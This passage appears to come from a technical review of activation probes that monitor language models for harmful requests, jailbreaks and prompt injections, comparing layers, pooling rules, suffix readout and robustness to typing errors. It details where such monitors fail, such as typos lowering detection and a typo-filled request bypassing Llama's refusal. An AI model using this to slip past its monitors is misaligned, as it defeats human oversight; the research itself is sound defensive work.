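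To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to break up the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A simple classifier that only counts short word sequences also did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, mostly scoring above 95%.

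Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. That fairly describes their probes, but the training data is largely responsible. If nearly every training prompt with a certain phrasing is harmful, a classifier can fit those prompts using the phrasing alone. Fomin trained on 16 datasets at a time and detected 91% of AdvBench prompts from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% for Wang and colleagues' better probe on that model. The improvement on HarmBench was smaller, from 29% to 43%.

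Wang and colleagues never varied the token position, but they did compare three layers, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set. Each cell gives the accuracy on familiar data, then on AdvBench:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2% / 24.0% | 99.7% / 38.4% | 99.6% / 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9% / 23.3% | 99.6% / 31.7% | 99.5% / 41.7% |
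| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% / 32.5% | 99.9% / 46.0% | 99.6% / 43.4% |

The first layer performs worst everywhere. Of the other two, the middle layer is more accurate on familiar data in all three models, by 0.1 to 0.3 points, but in Llama it scores 10 points lower than the remaining layer on AdvBench. One test dataset is limited evidence, and no layer makes a probe with this training data perform well on AdvBench.

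### The gap with more varied training data

Fomin's collection has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" here covers not just harmful requests and jailbreaks, but also attempts to extract a secret password and prompt injections, which are instructions that hijack a model and often sit inside an email, a document or the output of a software tool. After merging a small password dataset into a much larger one, Fomin had 17 folds. Six datasets are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign, and six are mixed.

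The probe is a logistic regression on a single activation. Held-out AUROC was 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin reports that these scores are 8.0 to 16.5 points below the cross-validation scores, though the rounded figures for Qwen-3.5-2B give a gap of 16.9 points.

Results vary widely around these averages, both between datasets and between models. Six datasets have an official test split, so we can compare probes trained on a dataset's own training prompts with probes that never saw the dataset. On SafeGuard, the two differed by 1.2 points. On Jayavibhav, a set of jailbreaks and injections with an equal number of benign prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 99% of the injections and the Qwen-3.5-2B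 probe caught none.

If dataset clues cause the gap, removing them should help. Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the source dataset and deleted them before training. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, but rose by 21 points on LLMail (injections in emails) and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, at least in this model. Six other standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, changed average accuracy by one point or less.

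### Five layers and two token positions

Fomin also ran the probe on Llama-3.1-8B at two token positions and five layers (19, 23, 25, 27 and 31, the last layer). Both positions are among the five tokens that Llama's chat template adds after the user's text. One is the first of the five, a marker that closes the user's turn, and the other is the last, a line break just before the model's answer. Fomin calls the marker the "last user-message token", but it belongs to the template, so Fomin did not test the last token of the user's text. Fomin tested the line break only at layers 27 and 31.

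These are held-out accuracies at a threshold of 0.5. The datasets shown are all or nearly all malicious, so accuracy is roughly the share of attacks caught.

| Layer and token | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | InjecAgent | LLMail | BIPIA | All prompts | Mean of 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, marker | 93.5 | 45.5 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 58.4 | 7.4 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| 23, marker | 91.0 | 43.0 | 79.3 | 99.8 | 56.4 | 7.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
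| 25, marker | 89.2 | 44.5 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 14.2 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| 27, marker | 89.0 | 44.8 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 84.0 | 59.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| 31, marker | 90.8 | 42.8 | 78.6 | 98.9 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| 27, line break | 95.2 | 65.0 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 24.1 | 49.8 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| 31, line break | 97.7 | 65.0 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 29.1 | 63.3 | 78.9 | 80.9 |

Across all prompts, accuracy is clearly higher at later layers, but most of the eight-point rise between layers 25 and 27 comes from BIPIA, a dataset that hides instructions in emails, code and tables. BIPIA makes up one-seventh of the prompts, and accuracy on it rises from 14% to 60%. Without BIPIA, accuracy at the marker is between about 82% and 86% for all five layers. The BIPIA result may also partly depend on the threshold, because Fomin found that the best threshold for that dataset is 0.01, not 0.5.

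The advantage of late layers on BIPIA doesn't carry over to a larger model either. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe at layer 50 of 80 had 60% accuracy on BIPIA, compared with 42% for one at the last layer. On InjecAgent, the last layer was better, with 65% accuracy compared with 29%. Over all prompts, the two layers had nearly the same accuracy, 83.0% and 82.5%.

The line break is less accurate than the marker over all prompts, mostly because of one dataset, LLMail. Fomin describes the line break as consistently worse, but at layer 31 it scores higher than the marker on 11 of the 17 datasets and lower on five. LLMail has about 10,000 prompts, and accuracy on it is 71% at the marker and 29% at the line break. That difference lowers the line break's overall accuracy by four points, which is more than the overall gap between the two positions. When every dataset counts equally, the line break is slightly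 ahead at layer 31 and slightly behind at layer 27.

The columns relevant to a harmfulness probe in the narrow sense are AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. The probe does better at the line break than at the marker on all three, at both layers. On HarmBench, it catches 65% of prompts at the line break and 43% to 45% at the marker, depending on the layer. At layer 31, false alarms rose on one of the five benign datasets, fell on three and stayed the same on the other. This suggests that the gain doesn't come from generally higher scores on everything, which should have raised false alarms too.

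One possible reason is that the line break comes directly before the answer, where the model may already have computed whether to refuse. A refusal signal would help a probe detect plain harmful requests, but it would help little with an injection buried in an email, which the model may not classify as something to refuse. This explanation would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding about refusal at the end of the turn, but Fomin didn't test it.

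A threshold-free comparison also favours the line break, but it used sparse autoencoder features rather than raw activations. Fomin passed layer-27 activations through the autoencoder, a network that represented each one with a few of 131,072 features. Over the mixed datasets, probes on these features had a mean AUROC of 0.904 at the line break and 0.867 at the marker. However, 46% of the most important features at the line break depended on a particular dataset, compared with 30% at the marker.

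### Five probe designs on 29 datasets

David and colleagues used the same protocol to compare pooling rules on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. These include all of Fomin's datasets, and Fomin is a co-author, so the two studies are not independent. Every probe uses layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. The team says it reproduced Fomin's layer finding on the larger collection but gives no figures.

The single-position design is a linear probe at the marker that closes the user's turn. The second design is a linear probe on the average of the last 16 activations. The other three pass every token of the user's turn through the same kind of small neural network, then combine the results in different ways. The MLP design takes the mean, and the other two use attention pooling and MultiMax.

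| Design | Mean AUROC (standard deviation) | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy, all prompts | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 0.814 (0.164) | 0.796 | 77.5% | 38.9% |
| Mean of last 16 | 0.863 (0.127) | 0.845 | 80.0% | 44.3% |
| MLP, mean of all | 0.844 (0.131) | 0.747 | 79.8% | 40.6% |
| Attention, all | 0.918 (0.057) | 0.810 | 81.0% | 46.3% |
| MultiMax, all | 0.879 (0.084) | 0.839 | 82.1% | 44.3% |

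In ordinary cross-validation, the marker probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On datasets left out of training, it caught 39%, and the best design caught only 46%.

AUROC compares malicious prompts with benign ones, so a fold needs both. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both. Nine contain only malicious prompts and give just a catch rate, while 13 contain only benign prompts and give just a false positive rate. The means and standard deviations for AUROC therefore cover seven folds. Attention's mean AUROC is 0.039 higher than MultiMax's, a gap smaller than either design's standard deviation. Because the study tests all designs on the same seven folds, a fold-by-fold comparison would be more informative than the standard deviations, but the study doesn't report AUROC for each fold.

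The attention, MultiMax and MLP designs share a network and differ in pooling, so the differences between their mean AUROCs (0.918, 0.879 and 0.844) are evidence about the effect of pooling. The probes in the first two rows of the table are both linear, and averaging 16 positions adds 0.049 to the mean AUROC. The attention probe differs from the marker probe in pooling and also has a more flexible classifier, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pooling.

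Pooled AUROC gives a different order, with the mean of the last 16 tokens first and attention third. The team computes it by putting the predictions from all seven folds into one list and comparing every malicious prompt with every benign one. Each fold has its own probe, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, while another gives 0.4 and 0.1. Both rank their prompts perfectly, so the mean AUROC is 1. In the pooled list, the second malicious prompt (0.4) falls below the first benign one (0.6), so one of the four pairs is wrong and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. David and colleagues attribute the MLP design's low pooled AUROC to such differences in scale between probes.

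AgentDojo, which contains injections against AI agents, and BIPIA also supply about 65% of the malicious prompts in the seven folds but only about 5% of the benign ones. Pooled AUROC therefore depends mainly on whether attacks from these two datasets score higher than benign prompts from the other five, which are scored by different probes. Mean AUROC seems better for ranking designs, although it doesn't reflect a deployed monitor's need for one threshold across all its traffic. Fomin's headline AUROCs are pooled, so part of the reported gap from cross-validation may likewise come from scores on different scales.

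On AgentDojo and BIPIA the designs practically swap places. These are accuracies at a threshold of 0.5, and for xLAM, a benign set of requests that use software tools, accuracy is the share of prompts the probe correctly passed:

| Held-out dataset | Marker only | Mean of last 16 | MLP, mean | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.7 | 53.2 | 84.0 | 77.5 | 28.4 |
| BIPIA | 40.4 | 55.5 | 32.9 | 36.7 | 58.5 |
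| InjecAgent | 100.0 | 90.2 | 35.8 | 56.1 | 6.6 |
| LLMail | 79.0 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 22.7 | 22.4 |
| xLAM (benign) | 7.3 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| AdvBench | 96.0 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| HarmBench | 43.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7 | 91.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

The MLP design is the best on AgentDojo and the worst on BIPIA. MultiMax is the best on BIPIA, but on AgentDojo it catches about a third as much as the MLP. Testing on only one of these datasets would therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about pooling.

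The InjecAgent and xLAM rows suggest why. Both datasets involve software tools, but InjecAgent is all malicious and xLAM all benign. The marker probe catches every InjecAgent attack and also flags 93% of the harmless xLAM requests. MultiMax passes nearly all of xLAM and misses 93% of InjecAgent. A probe that judged prompts only by the presence of tool formatting could produce either pattern, depending on which way it leaned. With xLAM left out, InjecAgent is still in the training data as evidence that tool formatting is malicious, and with InjecAgent left out, xLAM is evidence for the opposite. The perfect score of the marker probe on InjecAgent is therefore nothing to admire. (All five designs flag at least 97% of APIGen-MT, another benign tool dataset.)

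These few datasets also strongly affect the accuracy over all prompts. The attention probe leads the marker probe by 3.5 points on that measure, and xLAM alone accounts for 2.7 of those points.

Results are more consistent on the three datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Attention, MultiMax and the mean of the last 16 tokens all beat the marker probe on AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, by more than 20 points on HarmBench. On a benign dataset of ordinary user prompts, these three flag only 3.0% to 4.7%, compared with 7.9% for the marker probe, so their advantage doesn't come just from flagging more prompts. The MLP design does worse than the marker probe on AdvBench and only slightly better on WildJailbreak, which suggests that a plain average over the full turn doesn't bring the same benefit.

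The choice of training data can matter more than layer, token position or pooling. Both studies tested a linear probe at the same token and layer of Llama-3.1-8B on OpenOrca, a benign set of instructions. Fomin's probe classified 98% of the held-out prompts as benign, while David and colleagues' probe classified 61% as benign. The probes also differed in how they were fitted, but their HarmBench results were nearly identical, at 42.8% and 43.0%.

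### Pooling for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues also found an advantage in using many tokens, although their probes detect high-stakes conversations, such as a patient's question about medication, and not just harmful ones. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, crisis-related messages and attacks on chatbots. To limit accidental clues, they removed synthetic examples that a word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

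Six pooling rules were compared on Llama-3.3-70B: the last token, the mean, the maximum, the highest rolling mean, attention, and a softmax rule that averages token scores and gives more weight to the higher ones. Attention did best overall, but only slightly better than softmax and the mean. The last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and the rolling mean were weaker on most datasets but scored close to the best rules on one set of doctor–patient dialogues, perhaps because individual words there reveal the stakes.

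McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging stakes often requires the whole conversation, which favours pooling rules that use every token. This argument is less convincing for harmfulness, because one sentence can be enough to make a conversation harmful. The plain mean did well in their tests, and best of all when training data was scarce, but the average over the full turn did poorly in the 29-dataset comparison. The two studies used different classifiers, models and targets, so it is unclear whether the mean is a safe choice for harmfulness.

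All six rules used layer 31 of 80, which the team had picked with an early version of its probe. Llorente-Saguer found that the best layer can change with the pooling rule, so the last token might have done better at another layer, though it would have to improve a lot to catch up.

### Choosing a layer without looking at the test

Designers usually try several layers and keep the one that scores best. On validation data from the same sources as the training data, the layers score nearly the same, and the top one can be the wrong choice for new data, as the middle layer was for Llama in the AdvBench test by Wang and colleagues. Choosing the layer on the test data avoids this mistake, but the best score then overstates how well the probe will do elsewhere, because some layers suit that test set by chance.

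Fomin selected the layer and position by held-out accuracy for some of the models, so the true gap for Gemma and Qwen is probably somewhat larger than the published one. For Llama, Fomin kept layer 31 as a default although layer 27 had done slightly better over all prompts, so the Llama result should be less inflated. David and colleagues then adopted layer 31, citing a sweep over datasets that are also in their own test.

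McKenzie and colleagues use a better procedure for choosing a pooling method. They chose attention pooling using development data from four of the outside datasets, then tested on separate examples, including two datasets with no development data. Softmax pooling did slightly better on the test, which can happen when the candidates are close and the choice is made without the test data. This procedure needs labelled data from outside the training sources. The team also found that further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe, so a designer who has such data can use it to train the probe as well as to pick a layer.

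Another option is to avoid picking a layer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, join the activations of all layers into one long vector g(x) for each token x and measure its angle to the corresponding vectors of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

R_j(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_j) / (|g(x)| |g(a_j)|) )

where a_j is the j-th anchor and |g| is the length of g. The probe uses these angles, one per anchor, in place of the activations. When the model has written an answer, the team averages the angles over its tokens. (This differs from averaging the activations first, because arccos is not linear.)

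The task was to predict whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a prompt and its answer unsafe. When training and test data came from the same dataset and model, the angles gave an AUROC of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for an ordinary probe at a fixed layer about 80% of the way up. The method is mainly meant for moving a probe to another model without retraining, where AUROC was 0.864 and 0.836. Although the method uses all layers, the cosine in the formula gives more influence to those with longer activation vectors, so the designer no longer controls how much each layer counts.

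A designer who does want to pick a layer can repeat the leave-one-dataset-out idea inside itself. For each held-out dataset, choose the layer and position that do best on the other datasets, and only then score the one left out. Fomin's published accuracies allow a rough version of this for the seven combinations in the sweep:

| How to choose the layer and position | Mean accuracy over 17 datasets |
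|---|---|
| The best for each dataset, after seeing its result | 85.8% |
| The best single combination, after seeing all results | 81.4% |
| The best on the other 16 datasets | about 78% |

The last method picks the best single combination, layer 27 at the marker, for nearly every dataset. The exception that lowers accuracy the most is LLMail. There the method picks the line break at layer 31, because it does best on the other 16 datasets, but it catches only 29% of LLMail's attacks, compared with 84% for layer 27 at the marker. The calculation is approximate because the probes behind the other 16 accuracies had LLMail in their training data. An exact version would train a probe for every pair of left-out datasets, or 952 probes for the seven combinations. Fomin reports that each logistic regression takes minutes.

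## Typing errors and reading from an added suffix

An unfamiliar dataset differs from a probe's training data in topic, style, length and format, so if accuracy falls, we can't tell which difference caused it. A controlled edit avoids this problem by changing only one thing. David and colleagues added ordinary typing errors to prompts, without targeting harmful words, then measured how far the errors moved the model's activations and how many attacks the probes missed as a result. They cite an earlier experiment in which Yu and colleagues deliberately misspelled the harmful keywords in AdvBench prompts, which cut probe accuracy from about 95% to 80%.

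### How far one typo moves an activation

The team took 100 OpenOrca prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard. They used only replacements that left the token count unchanged, so each token in the edited prompt had a counterpart in the original. At the edited token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length hardly changed. This was true of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B at four depths each, with no consistent trend from early to late layers.

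The effect fades quickly over the tokens that follow. In Llama it fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four depths. The same happened at the deepest layer tested in the other two models, although Qwen3 had some bumps in its middle layers. Larger changes fade at about the same relative rate. Replacing a final question mark with a slash turned the activation at that token by 59.9°, while replacing it with a full stop turned it by 24.7°, but the two decay curves nearly coincide when each is scaled to its starting value. The effects of two typos partly add up. After the second, the change was about 1.6 to 2 times as large as with the first alone.

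One likely reason for the decay is that the model can correct a typo better at later positions. The edited token starts from the wrong piece of a word and can attend only to the text before it, while a later token starts from an intact piece and can attend to words on both sides of the error. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified attention heads that help repair typos using broad context, and found that neurons in the middle layers do most of the context-dependent repair. Dilution could also contribute, because one altered token is a small share of the text that a later token draws on.

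### The angle where the probe reads

A turn of 43° to 56° affects a single-position probe only if the probe reads the edited token. At the end-of-turn position, the angles are smaller. These are for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Distance from the probe's position | Angle at that position | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° | 0.59 |
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 0.82 |
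| Question mark to full stop | 1 token | 7.9° | 1.38 |
| Question mark to slash | 1 token | 26.4° | 4.57 |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 5.95 |

The last column follows from geometry. When an activation x of length R turns by an angle θ to x′ without changing length, it moves a distance

|x′ − x| = 2R · sin(θ/2)

A linear score changes by w·(x′ − x), which can't exceed the distance between x and x′ multiplied by the length of w. The table uses R = 10 and a w of length 1. The largest possible change in score is 5.6 times as large for a turn of 26.4° as for a turn of 4.7°. The cosine similarities for these turns are much closer, at 0.896 and 0.997.

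These are upper limits, which a score reaches only if the activation moves exactly along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w, so the angle alone isn't enough to predict how much a probe will degrade.

David and colleagues' discussion gives 43° to 56° as the rotation at the end-of-turn position, but they measured that range at the edited token. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the team's summary of the work, compares the same range with the 34.6° between different prompts and concludes that a typo moves a representation further than a change of prompt. None of the four edits in the table moves it that far at the position the probe reads, although the angle there can be large in short or heavily misspelled prompts. It was 44.2° for "What is the capital of Crance?", where the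 typo is almost at the end, and 30.6° to 45.8° in three other examples.

### Errors near the end and errors throughout

The team measured the effect on detection with the five probe designs from its 29-dataset comparison, all trained on clean text. The tests used ordinary cross-validation, so the test data came from the same datasets as the training data and only the errors were new.

One set of edits is localized near the end of the message and combines up to five changes: a typo in the last word, a typo in an earlier word, a misplaced capital, a full stop in place of a final question mark, and an added or deleted final full stop. Not every change fits every prompt, and the average is 3.3 character edits per prompt. The other set is distributed, with a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. The team intended this set as a stress test, not a model of normal typing.

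The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points:

| Probe | Errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Single position (end of turn) | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | −0.87 | −4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | −0.30 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.48 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.48 | −3.9 |

With typing errors near the end, the single-position probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The team reset the threshold on the misspelled text to keep false positives at 1%, so a uniform shift in scores would not have lowered the detection rate. But the scores shifted unevenly. The median change for malicious prompts was zero, while 5% of them lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 5% of benign prompts gained at least 0.185. A small group of benign prompts can raise the threshold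 while a small group of malicious prompts falls below it.

A small neural network that used only the end-of-turn activation lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. The weakness therefore seems to come from relying on that activation, not from the probe being linear.

The averaged MLP is the least affected design in the first column and by far the most affected in the second. To see how this can happen, suppose each correctly spelled token in a 100-token attack scores 1 and each misspelled token scores −1. Three errors lower the mean only to 0.94, but a probe that reads one of the misspelled tokens gets −1. If half the tokens contain errors, the mean falls to 0, while a probe that reads a correctly spelled token still gets 1. The maximum is 1 in both cases. David and colleagues attribute the reversal to averaging, which counts all tokens equally, whereas attention and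 MultiMax can rely on the less affected ones.

But averaging can't fully explain the 16.8-point loss. When every second word has a typo, the last 16 tokens also contain misspelled words, yet the probe that uses their mean lost only 4.5 points. That probe is linear, while the MLP probe passes each token through a neural network before averaging. A linear probe averaged over all tokens would separate the effect of averaging from that of the network, but the team didn't test one.

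The distributed typos also change the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of answers to clean and misspelled prompts from the three models, and judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. With errors near the end, 82% to 96% of the answers were equivalent, depending on the model and type of prompt, but with typos in every second word only 50% to 76% were. Llama refused a clean question about breaking into the Pentagon, but described the building's security measures when the question was full of typos. Since Zhao and colleagues found refusal encoded at the end of the turn, some of the single-position probe's 6.9-point loss could reflect weaker refusal, though the team didn't test this.

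### Suffix readout and the forked cache

If the effect of a typo fades within ten tokens, a probe can avoid most of it by reading further along. The user's message has no further tokens, so David and colleagues add some. Suffix readout works as follows:

1. The model processes the message up to the end-of-turn position. At each layer it stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the attention of later tokens will need. This store is the KV cache.
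2. The server makes a temporary branch, or fork, of the cache and adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens in a system block after the user's turn. In the wording that Zenity Labs published, it begins "Before responding, take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above."
3. The model processes only the new tokens, which draw on the stored keys and values of the message.
4. The probe scores the activation at the last token of the suffix. The designer has to train it at that position too.
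5. The server discards the branch, and the model writes its answer from the original end-of-turn position.

The suffix does not change the answer, because a token's keys and values never depend on later tokens. Several probes can also share one processed message, each with its own short suffix.

The processing time the suffix adds depends on how busy the server is and how long the prompts are. On one A100 graphics processor, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds for a single prompt. In batches of 32 prompts of about 75 tokens, it increased processing time by 35%, adding 71 milliseconds to the original 201. For prompts of about 1,530 tokens, the increase was only 3%.

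*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that reuses the cache without training a probe. It appends several short answer openings, some agreeing to the request and some refusing it. The score is the average log-probability the model assigns to the refusals minus the average for the agreements. This measures the model's tendency to refuse, so a jailbreak that suppresses refusal should also lower the score.

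On familiar datasets, suffix readout nearly eliminated the loss from typing errors near the end of the message. The suffix probe caught 99.3% of clean attacks and 98.7% of misspelled ones, a loss of 0.6 points. David and colleagues also retrained the end-of-turn probe on text with random combinations of similar errors. The retrained probe caught 97.5% of clean attacks and 93.8% of misspelled ones, a loss of 3.7 points. Of the misspelled attacks, the original probe missed 14.6%, the retrained one 6.2% and the suffix probe 1.4%. However, retraining adds no computation when the probe runs, and the two methods could be combined.

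The team tested the suffix probe only on errors near the end of the message. The probe may help less when every second word has a typo, because the suffix tokens would still depend on a message full of errors.

Distance from the error is probably only one reason the suffix works. In a separate test with a single typo, putting the suffix in a system block instead of the user's message roughly halved the angle at the end of the suffix, reducing it by 9° at layer 31. That leaves about 9°, more than the 4.7° at the end-of-turn position ten tokens after a typo. The typos may have been at different distances in the two tests, but the probe's small loss suggests that much of the remaining movement is in directions that hardly affect its score.

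### The suffix on unseen datasets

The repair didn't carry over to datasets left out of training. On the seven mixed datasets, the mean changes in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points, were:

| Probe | Errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Single position (end of turn) | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Single position with suffix | −4.5 | not tested |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.1 |
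| MLP, mean of all tokens | −1.5 | −5.1 |
| Attention, all tokens | +1.4 | −2.5 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −1.0 | −6.2 |

The suffix raised the single-position probe's detection rate on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%, slightly above attention pooling. But it didn't reduce the loss from typing errors, which was 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without. Relative to the clean-text detection rates, the losses were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.0%. The suffix probe still caught more misspelled attacks, 42.7% compared with 35.4%, because its clean-text rate was higher.

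The average loss without a suffix looks small partly because the probe already misses most attacks on some datasets. On AgentDojo it caught only 0.5% of attacks without typing errors, so errors could lower detection by at most 0.5 points. On SafeGuard and Jailbreak Classification, where it caught 93.5% and 82.4%, errors near the end lowered detection by 8.1 and 11.2 points, close to the loss on familiar data.

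The ranking of pooling rules also changes between familiar and new data. With typos in every second word, the averaged MLP's loss fell from 16.8 points to 5.1, while MultiMax went from one of the smallest losses to the largest. Only attention had one of the two smallest losses from distributed typos in both tests. Seven datasets with such uneven baselines can't establish a ranking, but the results show that robustness to typos on familiar data poorly predicts robustness on new data.

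These probe results all come from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, although the team measured rotation and decay in three models. Another layer might well give different losses. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, averaged activations over all tokens for clean and misspelled problems and compared the averages at every layer. In Llama-3-8B the difference grew with depth and was about five times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the shallowest third. It also grew with depth in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B it was largest in the early layers and then shrank.

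A pooled probe on misspelled text may therefore work poorly at the final layer of Llama but better at the final layer of Gemma-2. Only a test of the probe could confirm this, because larger changes in activations don't always do more damage. Llama-3-8B had several times the final-layer difference of Phi-3.5, yet after typing errors it still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5.

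### Suffixes that ask for a classification

The suffix above only tells the model to reflect on the message. Since the user never sees it, a designer could use it to ask about the property the probe should detect. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, had already tried this with a version of GPT-4o. They placed a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after a text and trained a probe at the last token. This worked better than a last-token probe without the question, especially when labelled examples were scarce, and the benefit generally remained when the language changed. Also stating the task before the text helped only slightly more. Without the question, averaging normalised activations over all tokens was much worse than reading the last token, unlike in several of the comparisons on harmful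 prompts.

David and Fomin tested which part of such an instruction helps. Their suffixes, about 29 tokens long, range from an unrelated fact about the ocean to an instruction to begin the answer by classifying the input. One version of that instruction uses the class names "malicious" and "benign", and another uses only "A" and "B". The probe reads the last token of the suffix, before the model writes any answer.

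They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and ran leave-one-dataset-out tests on nine benchmarks with malicious prompts. They compared every benchmark's malicious prompts with the same pool of benign ones. The changes relative to a probe with no suffix were:

| Suffix | AUROC: Llama | Qwen | Gemma | TPR at 1% FPR: Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
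| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Naming the real classes raised mean detection from 30.9% to 50.5% in Llama, from 30.2% to 34.7% in Qwen and from 17.8% to 42.0% in Gemma. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" did about as well by AUROC. At the strict threshold, the real names added 28.0 points over these labels in Llama, 6.6 in Gemma and only 0.3 in Qwen, with a gain on every benchmark in Llama and Gemma.

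AUROC can be misleading here. On HarmBench with Llama, the suffix with "A" and "B" raised AUROC from 0.809 to 0.900 but lowered the detection rate from 24.2% to 4.5%. With the real names, AUROC was 0.911 and the detection rate was 44.8%.

The instruction to read carefully lowered Llama's detection rate by 9.1 points, although a suffix with a similar meaning raised it by about 8 in the typing-error study. Both studies used layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B and left whole datasets out of training. They differed in the exact wording, the datasets and the benign prompts that set the threshold, and detection at 1% FPR is sensitive to all of these. A designer therefore can't assume that any neutral suffix will help on new data. David and Fomin didn't add typing errors to their benchmarks, so it is unclear whether a classification suffix protects against such errors.

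It is also unclear why the suffix helps. In Gemma, the directions that separate malicious from benign prompts in different benchmarks were almost unrelated without a suffix, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a classification suffix it was 0.90, so a direction learned from some benchmarks worked much better on another. David and Fomin argue that Llama and Qwen gain less because their directions already transfer well. This explanation fits Qwen but not Llama, which had the largest AUROC gain of the three models with the real class names.

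Almost any suffix helped probes that pool over all tokens. AUROC rose in 110 of 120 comparisons across four pooling rules, five suffixes and two layers in each model. The request to classify mattered less for these probes. At layer 27 of Llama, the fact about the ocean and the suffix with the real classes both raised AUROC by an average of 0.012 over the four rules. At layer 31, the average gain was 0.015 for the ocean fact and 0.019 for the real classes.

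A suffix can also partly replace pooling. In Llama, the single-position probe with the real class names in the suffix reached a mean AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.928 for attention pooling without a suffix. Combining the suffix with attention pooling raised it to 0.953. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 0.949, 0.936 and 0.956.

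## Transfer to new languages and encodings

A probe trained on English can work on a translated prompt only if the activations it reads represent the request and not just the English words. Probes at some layers should transfer much better than probes at others.

### What layers share across languages

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* gives the usual account of how layers differ by depth. Early layers encode surface form, such as token identity and punctuation, middle layers build meaning, and late layers determine what the task requires. It cites studies from 2019 to 2021, which examined older and smaller models.

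Newer measurements support the idea that languages share some representations in the middle layers, though not always at the same depth. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) translated AgentDojo into Chinese and trained linear probes at every layer of Qwen3-8B to detect whether the model had been exposed to an injection. The probes transferred best in both directions at layers 23 to 26 of 36. At layer 25, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, and the Chinese-trained probe had 0.976 on Chinese and 0.953 on English.

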